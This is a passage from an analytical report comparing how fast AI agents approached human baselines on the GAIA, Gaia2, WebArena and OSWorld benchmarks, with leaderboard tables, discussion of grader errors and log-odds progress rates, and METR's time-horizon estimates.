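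Developers can also submit repeatedly and keep the changes that raise their score. The public results file, Hugging Face's *results public*, has 3,384 entries for the test set. CustomGPT.ai's winning entry is labeled "v22", and the JoinAI system's score rose from 86.7% to 90.7% over four versions. Red Cell Partners says Trase gained partly by finding questions that network errors had spoiled in earlier tests and fixing the causes. Such fixes can improve an agent in general, but some of the gain may apply only to the 301 test questions.

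### Deep Research and the public questions

OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, often appears in the same rankings as the systems above. Steel.dev lists two scores for it, 67.36% with one attempt per question and 72.57% with 64 attempts combined into one answer. According to Red Cell Partners, the higher score was on the public validation set. The lower one presumably was too, since both come from OpenAI's February 2025 launch post. They can't be ranked against Trase's two scores, which were on the private set.

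Trase also ran on both sets in 2025, scoring 70.3% on the public questions and 66.8% on the private ones. The public set may be slightly easier, but results from one system are weak evidence for this.

The number of attempts matters as much as the set of questions. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on another scaffolded system, distinguishes Pass@1, the chance that a single run is correct, from Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N runs is. Pass@N overstates an agent's practical ability, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the N runs is correct. Deep Research's 72.57% is a third kind of score, for a single answer based on 64 attempts.

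Hugging Face has closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative". Hugging Face asks developers not to train on the public validation questions, but Red Cell Partners says these questions let participants train their models. A high validation score may therefore partly reflect training on the same questions.

### Single models in Princeton's scaffolds

The best systems on the test set combine several models. OPS-Agentic-Search uses six families: Qwen, Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. CustomGPT.ai uses Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images and OpenAI models where they help. Its scaffold checks every action and has a fallback for every outside service, including seven ways to fetch a web page. The company trained no model of its own and says the project cost about $30,000 over five months, including $7,000 to run the models.

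Princeton researchers instead tested one main model at a time in a shared scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 23 such runs on the 165 public questions, with 14 models and two scaffolds. The scaffolds are the team's Generalist Agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. The level scores below come from the team's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, and the top row from its page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. "High", "medium" and "low" refer to how much a model may reason before it acts.

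| Model | Scaffold | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | Generalist | 70.9% | | | | $180 |
| Claude Opus 4, high | Generalist | 64.8% | 71.7% | 67.4% | 42.3% | $666 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | Generalist | 64.2% | 67.9% | 64.0% | 57.7% | $122 |
| GPT-5, medium | Open Deep Research | 62.8% | 73.6% | 62.8% | 38.5% | $360 |
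| o4-mini, low | Generalist | 58.2% | 71.7% | 51.2% | 53.8% | $73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Generalist | 36.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 0% | $5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, reached 70.9% at about $1.09 per question. This may not be the record, because the Princeton page marks the run as off the frontier of best accuracy for the money. The most accurate run is always on that frontier, so another run must have scored as high or higher.

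The same team later tested 15 agents for reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The most accurate agent on the project's results page, *Benchmark: GAIA*, scores 79.2%. This is the highest GAIA score from Princeton, but still 13 points below the human score.

The 92% on the private set is higher than these scores, even though Trase's two results suggest that the private questions are, if anything, harder. Newer models may explain part of the gap, since OPS-Agentic-Search includes some from 2026, but they can't explain openJiuwen-deepagent's 92.4%. That agent is built around GPT-5, with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude in supporting roles, and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 62.8% in Open Deep Research. Most of the 30-point difference presumably comes from the additional models and tools, more computing per question, and months of tuning for GAIA.

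A few purpose-built systems can therefore fairly be said to have reached human level on GAIA, but a leading model with a browser and a general-purpose scaffold can't be assumed to answer the questions as reliably as the annotators did. Newer models may have closed this gap. The Princeton team has paused adding models to its leaderboard, and on OSWorld the best verified score for a single model rose from 63% to 86% between October 2025 and August 2026.

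### Gaia2 and a world that keeps changing

An agent can spend an hour on a GAIA question, and nothing it needs will change in the meantime. *ARE* (2025), a paper by Meta's researchers on simulation software, introduced a successor that runs on that software, called Gaia2, in which the environment can change while the agent works. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on it in *Gaia2*.

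Gaia2 takes place on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs, filled with an invented person's messages, contacts and appointments. The agent has 101 tools, such as one for sending an email. Many tasks require it to change something, which tasks in the original GAIA rarely did. Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, and modified versions of some of them bring the total to 1,120.

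Events happen on schedule, even while the model is thinking. In one scenario, a user wants the family's streaming password. The agent asks the user's mother for it in a chat app, and the user then asks the agent to send it to his father as soon as it arrives. The mother replies by email. An agent that only checks the chat app will miss her answer, so the agent has to notice the email and forward the password to the father.

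Seven groups of scenarios test different abilities. Ambiguity scenarios contain impossible, contradictory or unclear requests, and the agent should ask what the user means. In Adaptability scenarios, something changes during the task, such as a friend proposing another time for a flat viewing. Time scenarios have deadlines. In one, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering the cab and must order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

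| Group | What it tests | GPT-5, high | Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding and combining information | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| Execution | Long series of changes | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Ambiguity | Asking for clarification | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptability | Reacting to new events | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Noise | Coping with tool errors and distractions | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents | 17.9% | 32.5% |
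| Time | Meeting deadlines | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | | 42.1% | 37.8% |

The grader compares every action that changes something with a reference list and does not penalize any amount of reading. On 450 hand-labelled runs, its verdicts matched the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader consisting only of a language model.

GPT-5 scored zero on Time mostly because it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the model spent generating text, its score rose to 34.4%. Long reasoning helped GPT-5 on the other groups but made it miss the deadlines. With minimal reasoning, it scored 5.2% on Time but only 18.2% on average.

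The launch record of 42.1% is still the highest score on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*. Meta submitted all the entries itself. The newest dates from 30 September 2025, so the list includes no 2026 models and is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Gaia2 also lacks a human baseline like GAIA's 92%. Froger and colleagues say that an average annotator can solve every task, but they do not report a measured success rate. They also say that people were slower than all the models, partly because people had to use the simulator's interface. If GPT-5 is too slow for the Time scenarios, people given the same deadlines would probably miss some too, so their score could be well below 100%.

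## WebArena: the oldest of the three and the slowest to reach the human score

In July 2023, GPT-4 completed 14.4% of WebArena's 812 tasks, while the students completed 78.24% of the subset they attempted. More than three years later, no published score on the full benchmark has reached the students' figure. On the students' subset, the Japanese technology company NEC claims to have beaten them in August 2025, 25 months after WebArena's launch. The first verified result above the human score on OSWorld came 20 months after launch, and agents took 21 to 29 months to pass the human score on GAIA. WebArena is therefore clearly the slowest of the three only when measured on all 812 tasks.

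### From 14% to about 75%

GPT-4 scored 14.41% when Zhou and colleagues used a prompt that did not mention impossible tasks. Its score fell to 11.70% when they added the instruction they had given the students, to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 correctly identified 78% of the impossible tasks instead of 44%, but its success rate on the possible ones fell from 13.0% to 8.6%, presumably because it stopped too soon.

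Most of the full-benchmark scores in the table come from Steel.dev. The scores on the tasks that people attempted come from Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, the paper on NEC's agent. They calculated the other teams' scores on those tasks from published results.

| Date | System | Main model | All tasks | Tasks that people attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 14.4% | |
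| April 2024 | SteP | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5% | 40.8% |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI | Undisclosed | 57.1% | |
| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.7% | |
| December 2024 | ScribeAgent | GPT-4o and a fine-tuned Qwen model | 53.0% | |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Computer-Using Agent | 58.1% | |
| February 2025 | CUGA (IBM) | Undisclosed | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| August 2025 | cotomi Act (NEC) | Undisclosed | 75.7% (published May 2026) | 80.4% |
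| September 2025 | DeepSky Agent | Undisclosed | 66.9% | |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% | |
| January 2026 | OpAgent (Ant Group) | Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.3% (13 tasks left out) | |
| | Students | | | 78.2% |

Two of these scores don't cover all 812 tasks. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% for its system, and the 74.9% beside it comes from a smaller set of tasks, not a later improvement. WebTactix's score excludes 13 tasks whose results its developers marked "N/A". Its 594 correct runs are 73.2% of the full set.

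All four systems with scores on both sets of tasks did 2.6 to 7.3 points better on the tasks that people attempted than on the full benchmark. This may be because the students did one task per template, whereas the full benchmark gives more weight to templates with many variants. If people's scores dropped by as much as the systems' did, people would score about 71 to 76% on the full benchmark, and NEC's 75.7% might already match them.

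### How NEC's agent reached 80.4%

NEC planned to announce its agent at the end of 2025 but did so in August instead, according to NEC's *Automatically extracting tacit know-how to achieve the world's highest task success rate* (2026). Its claim came two months before the earliest comparable one on OSWorld.

Oyamada and colleagues count 179 tasks in the human test instead of 170, but the students' success rate is 78.2% either way. A score of 80.4% on 179 tasks is 144 passes, four more than the students' 140.

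NEC's agent received less help than most of its rivals. According to Oyamada and colleagues, SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent all had prompts with advice about the particular websites. NEC's agent was given only clarifications of the answer format.

The agent also got only one try at each task. At each step, the scaffold sampled several possible actions from the model, usually no more than five, and carried out the most common one. The scaffold could also divide a task among parallel sub-agents. Without these two additions, the agent scored 76.5%, or 137 passes, three fewer than the students.

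The published percentages imply that the additions helped the agent complete seven more of the 179 tasks but, surprisingly, only about four more of the other 633. The agent's lead over the students may therefore be partly due to luck.

Grading is a larger problem. Oyamada and colleagues found that WebArena's grader rejected some correct runs and accepted some incorrect ones, so three annotators checked every verdict by hand. The rival scores come from published results without this check. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that the check could make a large difference. Its audit of 23 WebArena runs graded as failures found that five (21.7%) were correct. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book.

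OpAgent failed 45 of the 179 tasks. If the same share of those failures were false, checking them by hand would overturn about ten. That would raise OpAgent's score to roughly 80%, level with NEC's agent, though removing any false passes would lower it. The students' score would probably rise less, because Zhou and colleagues traced the students' failures to real mistakes.

The evidence suggests that NEC's agent matched the students on these tasks, but a lead of four tasks under different grading is too small to show that it was better. The agent does not appear in Steel.dev's ranking, which does not rank results on selected tasks or with modified graders as full WebArena scores unless the entry states the set-up.

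### The apparent plateau of 2024

The best score rose by only one point between August 2024 and January 2025, from Jace.AI's 57.1% to Operator's 58.1%, mostly because Jace.AI's score was an early outlier. No other system on Steel.dev's list came within ten points of it until December. Jace.AI's system is proprietary, and the company reported the score itself.

Excluding Jace.AI, the best score rose from 33.5% in April 2024 to 45.7% in October, 53.0% in December and 61.7% in February 2025, or almost three points a month. It rose only ten points in the next eleven months, to OpAgent's 71.6%, while the best score on OSWorld more than doubled during 2025.

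The contrast is sharper when the same model is compared on both benchmarks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 58.9% on WebArena in February 2026, less than a point above Operator's score from a year earlier. On OSWorld, it scored 63.3%, almost twice the 32.6% of the OpenAI model behind Operator. Either something about WebArena held general models back, or it gave Operator an advantage.

### What IBM changed to reach 61.7%

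IBM's CUGA set the record in February 2025. *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how its developers built it. They tested early versions on small samples of WebArena tasks, studied the failures, changed the scaffold and moved to a larger sample. The samples grew from 22 tasks to 44, 90, 190 and finally all 812.

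The first version planned a step, acted and looked at the result. It completed 15% of the initial sample and struggled with long tasks, such as those that involved several sites or required working through a list. The team then split the planning between one agent that broke the task into parts and tracked progress, and others that handled the individual steps on each site. This version scored 37.8% on the 44-task sample.

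At that point the agent often chose the right action but could not carry it out. For example, it might try to select an option from a drop-down menu but fail to find or operate the menu. The team gave the agent immediate feedback on whether an action had worked, so that it could try another way if it hadn't. They also added screenshots to the text description of each page and used a separate agent to extract information.

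Later versions of CUGA reviewed their own reasoning and answers, which made results more consistent. The last changes addressed its lack of knowledge about the websites. CUGA explored each new site to build something like a site map, reworded vague requests, and gave the planners the parts of the map that a task seemed to need. Its final score on all 812 tasks was 61.7%.

It is unclear how many points each change added, because the 24-point rise from 37.8% to 61.7% combines better clicking, self-review and site knowledge, and the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Marreed and colleagues say site knowledge improved planning significantly but give no separate figure for it. They also tuned the agent on tasks that counted towards its final score, so some of the gain may be specific to WebArena.

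### Why progress was slow

Agents may have been slow to reach the human score on WebArena because its grader rejected correct answers. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on another computer-use agent, reports correcting wrong labels on 71 tasks, almost 9% of the benchmark. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of runs on a 165-task version, accepts answers that the grader had failed for their format, for harmless extra words or for not following an order that the task never specified.

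False fails cannot explain a stall near 58%, though, because later systems scored more than 70% on the same benchmark. CUGA's developers also list no grader errors among the problems they fixed to reach the record. A better case is that false fails hide how close agents are to the human score today. WebTactix failed about 27% of the tasks, and if a fifth of those failures were false and none of its passes were, its true success rate would be about 79%. (The audit's sample is so small that the share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 42%.)

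There is more evidence that agents lacked knowledge of the sites. WebArena has only a few websites, so a tip about one of them can help with dozens of tasks. OpAgent's developers wrote a set of tips for each site, and ColorBrowserAgent also uses prior knowledge of the sites. The two systems have almost the same total score but very different strengths:

| Site | ColorBrowserAgent | OpAgent |
|---|---|---|
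| Online shop | 72.9% | 59.2% |
| Store administration | 76.4% | 71.3% |
| Discussion forum | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| GitLab | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Map | 55.9% | 71.4% |

An agent that matched the better of the two systems on every site would score about 77% with the sites weighted equally, close to the students' score. The differences could come from the models as well as the tips, but a difference in general ability would not easily explain why one system leads by 14 points on the shop and the other by 16 on the map.

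Practice on the sites also helps. Guo and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, by letting it attempt the benchmark's own tasks without seeing the answers or any site tips. With five attempts per task, its success rate rose from 27.4% to 38.1%. Much of the gain came from the map site, where the rate rose from 8.2% to 42.3%, while no other site gained more than ten points. In a Japanese study of hints on a modified WebArena, Obara, Akimoto and colleagues found that specific details from an earlier task helped most when the two tasks were closely related.

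An agent doesn't need site knowledge to score well, since NEC's reached 75.7% without tips. A general improvement to how the agent reads pages helped a great deal. Its developers tested Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open model from Google, three times on each of 82 tasks from the repaired version of WebArena. The model completed 40.6% when given the full text description of each page. A plain-language list of what had changed since the last step, such as a new "Submit" button, raised this to 53.3%.

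Operator's early lead over later single models therefore most likely came from both its general skill and the site advice in its prompt, which could offset a weaker model. It is unclear whether Kimi K2.5 had similar advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the advice helped.

Developers may simply have lost interest in WebArena because it is hard to run. *Surfer 2* describes manual repairs to get the map working and tasks that can affect one another because changes to a site persist. This makes it impractical to run many tasks at once, so tests are slow and expensive. IBM found a way around the problem and cut some tests from days to hours, but each new team has to set up the sites itself.

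A loss of interest does not explain the plateau in late 2024, because Steel.dev lists twelve systems from August 2024 to February 2025. It could have contributed to the lack of progress from March to August 2025, when the list has only two entries, neither above 40%. OpenAI has no entry for its own models after Operator, but this is weak evidence that the company abandoned the benchmark, since developers can test models without appearing on the list.

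### The repaired version has no new human score

*WebArena Verified* is a repaired version of the same 812 tasks, with clearer instructions and stricter checks of what an agent changed on a site. It also includes WebArena Verified Hard, a subset of 137 difficult tasks that is cheaper to run.

The summary of their work doesn't mention testing people on the new version. Students would probably score somewhat higher on it, as with OSWorld's repairs, so an agent that scores 79% on it has not necessarily beaten them. The 53.3% for Gemma 4 is even less comparable because it covers only 82 tasks.

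### WebArena-Pro

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces WebArena's small group of sites with 20 self-hosted applications that imitate services such as Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb. Each of its 300 tasks was written separately instead of from a shared template, and 96 of them require more than one application. In one of these, the agent has to read a support ticket about a failing VPN connection, then create a page in a notes application that summarises the ticket and names the person responsible.

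This design makes site-specific tips less useful, because each tip applies to fewer tasks. Each task starts with a fresh copy of the applications, so an agent's mistakes on earlier tasks cannot affect it.

The grader is more likely to accept unexpected solutions. People wrote a list of criteria for each task, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. If a criterion has one unambiguous result, such as an exact name, a program's check is final. For other criteria, if the program's check fails, a second set of rules and then an AI model can still accept the run. This should reduce the number of correct runs marked as failures, but the AI model can also accept incorrect ones.

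In an earlier summary of *WebArena-Pro*, the best score was 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 50 steps per task. By November 2026 the record was 62.3%, shared by OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Both are coding agents that can also control a browser. Moonshot AI's Kimi 3.1 Pro followed at 60.7% in OpenCode, another coding agent.

Better models account for only part of that 25-point rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which originally scored 37.0%, scores 30.3% in a basic research scaffold and 48.0% in OpenCode in the November results. The two set-ups also differ in how the model receives sound and video, so the scaffold may not account for the whole 18-point difference.

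Tasks that span several applications remain harder. Codex completed 67.2% of single-application tasks and 52.1% of multi-application tasks. The gap was smaller for Claude Code, which completed 65.7% and 55.2%.

Sound is a more specific weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.3% of 23 tasks that depend on the content of a video, using tools that transcribe speech and extract still images. On tasks that depend on audio, it succeeded on only three of 20 (15.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro could listen to the recordings directly but completed only two.

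The launch score was low partly because Kerboua and colleagues tested each draft task on an AI agent and discarded those it completed on the first attempt. A second annotator then confirmed that the remaining tasks were feasible. The main text gives no human success rate, so agents' scores can't be compared with a human score like the students' 78%.

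## How the speeds compare once they are calculated the same way

Measured from each benchmark's launch, agents took 20 months to reach the human baseline on OSWorld, 21 to 29 on GAIA, and 25 on the WebArena tasks that people attempted. These times alone don't show where scores rose fastest, because the benchmarks launched at different times and their human baselines range from 72 to 92%. Adjusted for these differences, scores rose at about the same speed on OSWorld and GAIA. They rose more slowly on WebArena, mainly because of slow progress in 2025.

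### Four measures

Each measure compares the launch score with a later best score to date.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Months to the human baseline | Months from launch until the best score first equals or exceeds the human baseline |
| Points per month | (later score − launch score) ÷ months between them |
| Share of the gap closed | (later score − launch score) ÷ (human baseline − launch score) |
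| Change in log-odds per month | [ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1−p₀))] ÷ months between them, where p₀ and p₁ are the launch score and the later score as fractions |

Percentage points are the simplest unit, but they are misleading near 0 and 100%. An agent that improves from 50 to 60% gains ten points and cuts its failures by a fifth, from 50 to 40 in every hundred tasks. An agent that improves from 89 to 99% also gains ten points, but it cuts its failures from 11 to 1. Progress in points has to slow down near the top, because an agent at 90.2%, for example, can gain at most 9.8 more. Near zero, a score may barely move while agents get much better at individual steps, because one wrong step still fails the whole task.

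Log-odds correct for this. The odds are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. Going from 50 to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and going from 89 to 99% adds 2.50. If log-odds rise steadily, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits both S-shaped curves and straight lines to the best scores to date on five AI benchmarks.

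A drawback of the correction is that a handful of tasks can change the log-odds a lot when a score is close to 0 or 100%. On GAIA's 301 private questions, going from 274 to 278 correct answers adds 0.17 to the log-odds, which is more than a month of average progress, while going from 150 to 154 adds only 0.05. Log-odds are also calculated as if 100% were possible, so if a grader rejects some correct runs, they understate how close an agent is to the highest score it could get.

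### The three benchmarks side by side

| | OSWorld | GAIA | WebArena, tasks that people attempted | WebArena, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 2024 | November 2023 | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Launch score | 12.24% | 14.6% | 14.41% (on all tasks) | 14.41% |
| Later score | 72.6%, December 2025 | 92.36%, by April 2026 | 80.4%, August 2025 | 75.7%, published May 2026 |
| Months to the human baseline | 20 | 21 to 29 | 25 | Not reached |
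| Points per month | 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Share of the gap closed | 100% | 100% | 103% | 96% |
| Log-odds per month | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

At OSWorld's rate of 0.15, the odds of success doubled about every 4.7 months, rising from one success for every seven failures to more than five for every two. GAIA's odds doubled at least as fast. WebArena's odds doubled every 5.4 months on the tasks that people attempted and every eight months on all tasks.

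WebArena's rate depends heavily on which tasks and dates are used. GPT-4's launch score on the students' tasks is unknown, so the table uses its score on the full benchmark. Later systems scored 3 to 7 points higher on the students' tasks than on the full benchmark. If GPT-4 would also have scored five points higher, the rate would fall from 0.13 to 0.11. For the full benchmark, the table dates NEC's 75.7% to the paper by Oyamada and colleagues. If NEC had already reached that score when it announced its agent in August 2025, the rate would rise from 0.09 to 0.12.

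The choice of launch score is also debatable. On GAIA, the slowest possible rate would rise from 0.15 to 0.19 if we started from the roughly 5% scored by AutoGPT, which had to choose its own tools. On WebArena, Zhou and colleagues measured 11.70% when GPT-4 had the students' advice about impossible tasks. Starting from that score gives a rate of 0.14 on the students' tasks, almost the same as OSWorld's. A difference of one or two hundredths is therefore too small to rank the benchmarks.

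Agents closed the gap to human scores at similar speeds on OSWorld, WebArena and GAIA in the first year after each benchmark's launch, but the speeds diverged in the second. The share of the gap closed is always about 100% when agents reach the human score, so comparing benchmarks at the same time after launch is more useful. After 12 months, agents had closed 34% of the gap on OSWorld (counting OpenAI's score of 32.6%), 30% on WebArena and 27% on GAIA. After 20 months, they had closed all of it on OSWorld, 74% on WebArena and, if Trase's undated 2025 score came before August, about 67% on GAIA.

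The number of months agents need to reach the human baseline depends on which people took the test. The students' 78.24% is the lowest of several human scores on WebArena tasks. The OSWorld team's testers passed 88% of their sample. For *VideoWebArena* (2024), which adds video tutorials to such tasks, three of the researchers passed 82.6% of the WebArena tasks without a tutorial and 93.1% with one. NEC's 80.4% is higher than only the students' score, so agents have not yet reached human level on WebArena by any of the other measures.

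### How launch dates affect the ranking

Agents passed the three human baselines within about eight months, between August 2025 and April 2026, and the benchmarks were launched over a span of nine months. If agents had passed all three baselines on the same day in December 2025, they would have taken 20 months on OSWorld, 25 on GAIA and 29 on WebArena, and progress would have appeared fastest on OSWorld only because it was launched last.

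A benchmark's release date probably affected how fast its scores rose. New models and methods tend to raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that the best scores on its five benchmarks rose together, although they test different abilities. The record for a benchmark released in 2024 also does not include the slow months of 2023, when few developers were building agents.

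It is fairer to compare the benchmarks over roughly the same calendar period. The table therefore splits each benchmark's rise into two parts, before and after a score from late 2024 or January 2025.

| Benchmark | Earlier period | Log-odds per month | Later period | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 to January 2025 | 0.14 | January to December 2025 | 0.15 |
| GAIA | November 2023 to September 2024 | 0.12 | September 2024 to April 2026 | At least 0.16 |
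| WebArena, all tasks | July 2023 to January 2025 | 0.12 | January to December 2025 | 0.05 to 0.07 |

The higher figure for WebArena in 2025 assumes that NEC's full-benchmark score dates from that year. Even at that figure, WebArena's rate was less than half of OSWorld's over the same eleven months. WebArena kept pace with GAIA until about the start of 2025 and then fell behind, so its low ranking is due partly to its age and partly to a real slowdown in its published scores.

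### When each benchmark reached 72%

GAIA's human baseline is about 20 points higher than OSWorld's, so agents needed a higher score to match humans on GAIA. Using 72% as the target for all three benchmarks removes that difference.

| Benchmark | First score above 72% | Months from launch |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, public questions | February 2025 with 64 attempts combined, or by September 2025 with one main model | 15 or 22 |
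| WebArena, tasks that people attempted | August 2025 | 25 |
| OSWorld | December 2025 | 20 |
| WebArena, all tasks | February 2026 | 31 |

GAIA's September 2025 date comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, which gives 74.5% as the best result in Princeton's tests. That result presumably comes from the run that outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70.9%. The date for a single attempt could be earlier, since OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.4% in February. Both dates are for the public questions. On the private questions, the best dated evidence shows only that agents passed 72% sometime between Trase's 66.8% in 2025 and April 2026.

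The February 2026 score for the full WebArena is WebTactix's. It would stay above the bar, at 73.2%, if its 13 missing tasks counted as failures. NEC's agent would also clear the bar without its extra sampling and parallel sub-agents. It scored 74.4% without them, according to *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*, a page on Wizwand, which collects published results.

On this test, GAIA moves from last to first by calendar date. It crossed its human baseline late largely because that baseline is high, and going from 72% to 92% makes up more than a third of the whole climb in log-odds. OSWorld and the full WebArena are two months apart on the same test, although they launched nine months apart.

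A score of 72% on short desktop tasks may still take more or less skill than 72% on research questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale, from the scores of models that took overlapping sets of tests. This would be hard to do for the three agent benchmarks, because few of the record-setting agents ran on more than one of them.

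### Single models

Scaffolded systems made all the crossings described so far. Single models have reached the human baseline on only one of the three benchmarks, OSWorld, which took them 24 months, until April 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored less than a point above the students. Holo3's lead over the students is unlikely to be luck, because its 80.4% is the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The rate up to that date was 0.12 log-odds a month measured to Kimi K2.6's score and 0.14 measured to Holo3's.

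On GAIA, the best result in Princeton's shared scaffolds was 74.5% in September 2025, or 0.13 log-odds a month from launch. The Princeton team has since measured 79.2%, which closes 83% of the gap. (These scaffolds give the model tools as well as passing on its actions, so the comparison with OSWorld's single models is loose.)

Agents have closed the gap on WebArena at 0.07 log-odds a month, half the rate of the other two benchmarks. That rate is based on Kimi K2.5's score of 58.9% in February 2026, which closed 70% of the gap. Two months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8% in a research scaffold, according to Wizwand's *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)*. The rate may be low partly because few leading developers still report WebArena scores.

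### METR's comparison in human time

All four measures start from a percentage, which depends on how hard a benchmark's tasks are. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures ability in human working time instead. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first measured this on software and research tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to nine other benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena.

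The method assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. For a model with horizon h and a task that takes people time t, the equation is

ln(p/(1−p)) = β × log₂(h/t)

where p is the chance of success and β is how strongly task length affects it. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR's average β on its software tasks was about 0.6, which gives a chance of 65% on a task half as long as the horizon and 35% on one twice as long.

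METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and WebArena, not the results for each task that it needed to estimate both h and β. It therefore assumed that β was 0.6 for these benchmarks too, and tried different values of h until the equation, averaged over all the task lengths, gave the agent's actual score.

The task lengths for WebArena came from recordings of the human testers. For OSWorld, METR took the published human times and divided them by 0.7236, the students' success rate. The result is the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded.

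In early 2025, the time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software, mathematics and science questions. With a software horizon of about 100 minutes, this puts computer use at roughly one to two and a half minutes. Horizons in the software and reasoning group doubled every two to six months, and METR describes computer use as growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. That lag is consistent with the size of the gap, since 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling.

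METR suggests poor tooling as one explanation for the gap, since inaccurate clicking caused many of OSWorld's early failures. It adds that this may not explain WebArena, where agents could read the page as text.

OSWorld's result is one of the least certain in the study. The assumed β was never tested on computer use, the leaderboards mixed different scaffolds, and the method can be badly wrong when an agent's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. The first follow-up experiment on METR's list is to get task-by-task results for OSWorld and WebArena.

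*BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's approach more broadly, arguing that it relies on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and strong assumptions about task structure, which become less reliable as benchmarks grow more varied. *BRIDGE* instead estimates a task's difficulty from the models' results and then converts that difficulty to human time.

### What has been measured since

The scores since early 2025 are consistent with the growth METR found. If all tasks took the same time, dividing the monthly change in log-odds by 0.6 would give the number of times the time horizon doubles per month. On that assumption, OSWorld's rate of 0.15 a month implies a doubling about every four months up to December 2025, and WebArena's rates imply one every five to seven months. Real tasks vary in length, which makes a benchmark's average score less sensitive to the horizon, so the true doubling times would be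 somewhat shorter.

The same shortcut gives rough estimates of the horizons. OSWorld's median task takes about two and a half minutes after METR's correction. The launch score of 12.24% corresponds to a horizon of about 16 seconds, and the December 2025 score of 72.6% to about eight minutes.

Horizon estimates for later agents are less reliable because they extend well beyond the length of most OSWorld tasks. OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes people 1.6 hours, provides a check. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the original benchmark, which implies a horizon of about 17 minutes and a success rate of about 18% on a 1.6-hour task. It fully completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The close match may be partly luck, since OSWorld 2.0 grades more strictly and its human times come from skilled people instead of beginners.

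*OSWorld 2.0* found a weaker link between human time and agents' success in computer use than METR had found in software. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but a short task could still be hard because of what the agent had to see or react to. The paper concludes that software trends "transfer only partially" to computer use.

Nobody seems to have replaced METR's 2025 estimate with a direct measurement. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still gives the difference as 40 to 100 times. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR repeats that other fields show similar exponential growth with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

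The software trend has sped up. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts it at about four months since 2023 on METR's revised tasks. If computer use has kept doubling every four months, it is improving at the same rate as software but is still about two years behind. Agents could pass the students on OSWorld despite this lag because the students' tasks took only about two minutes.

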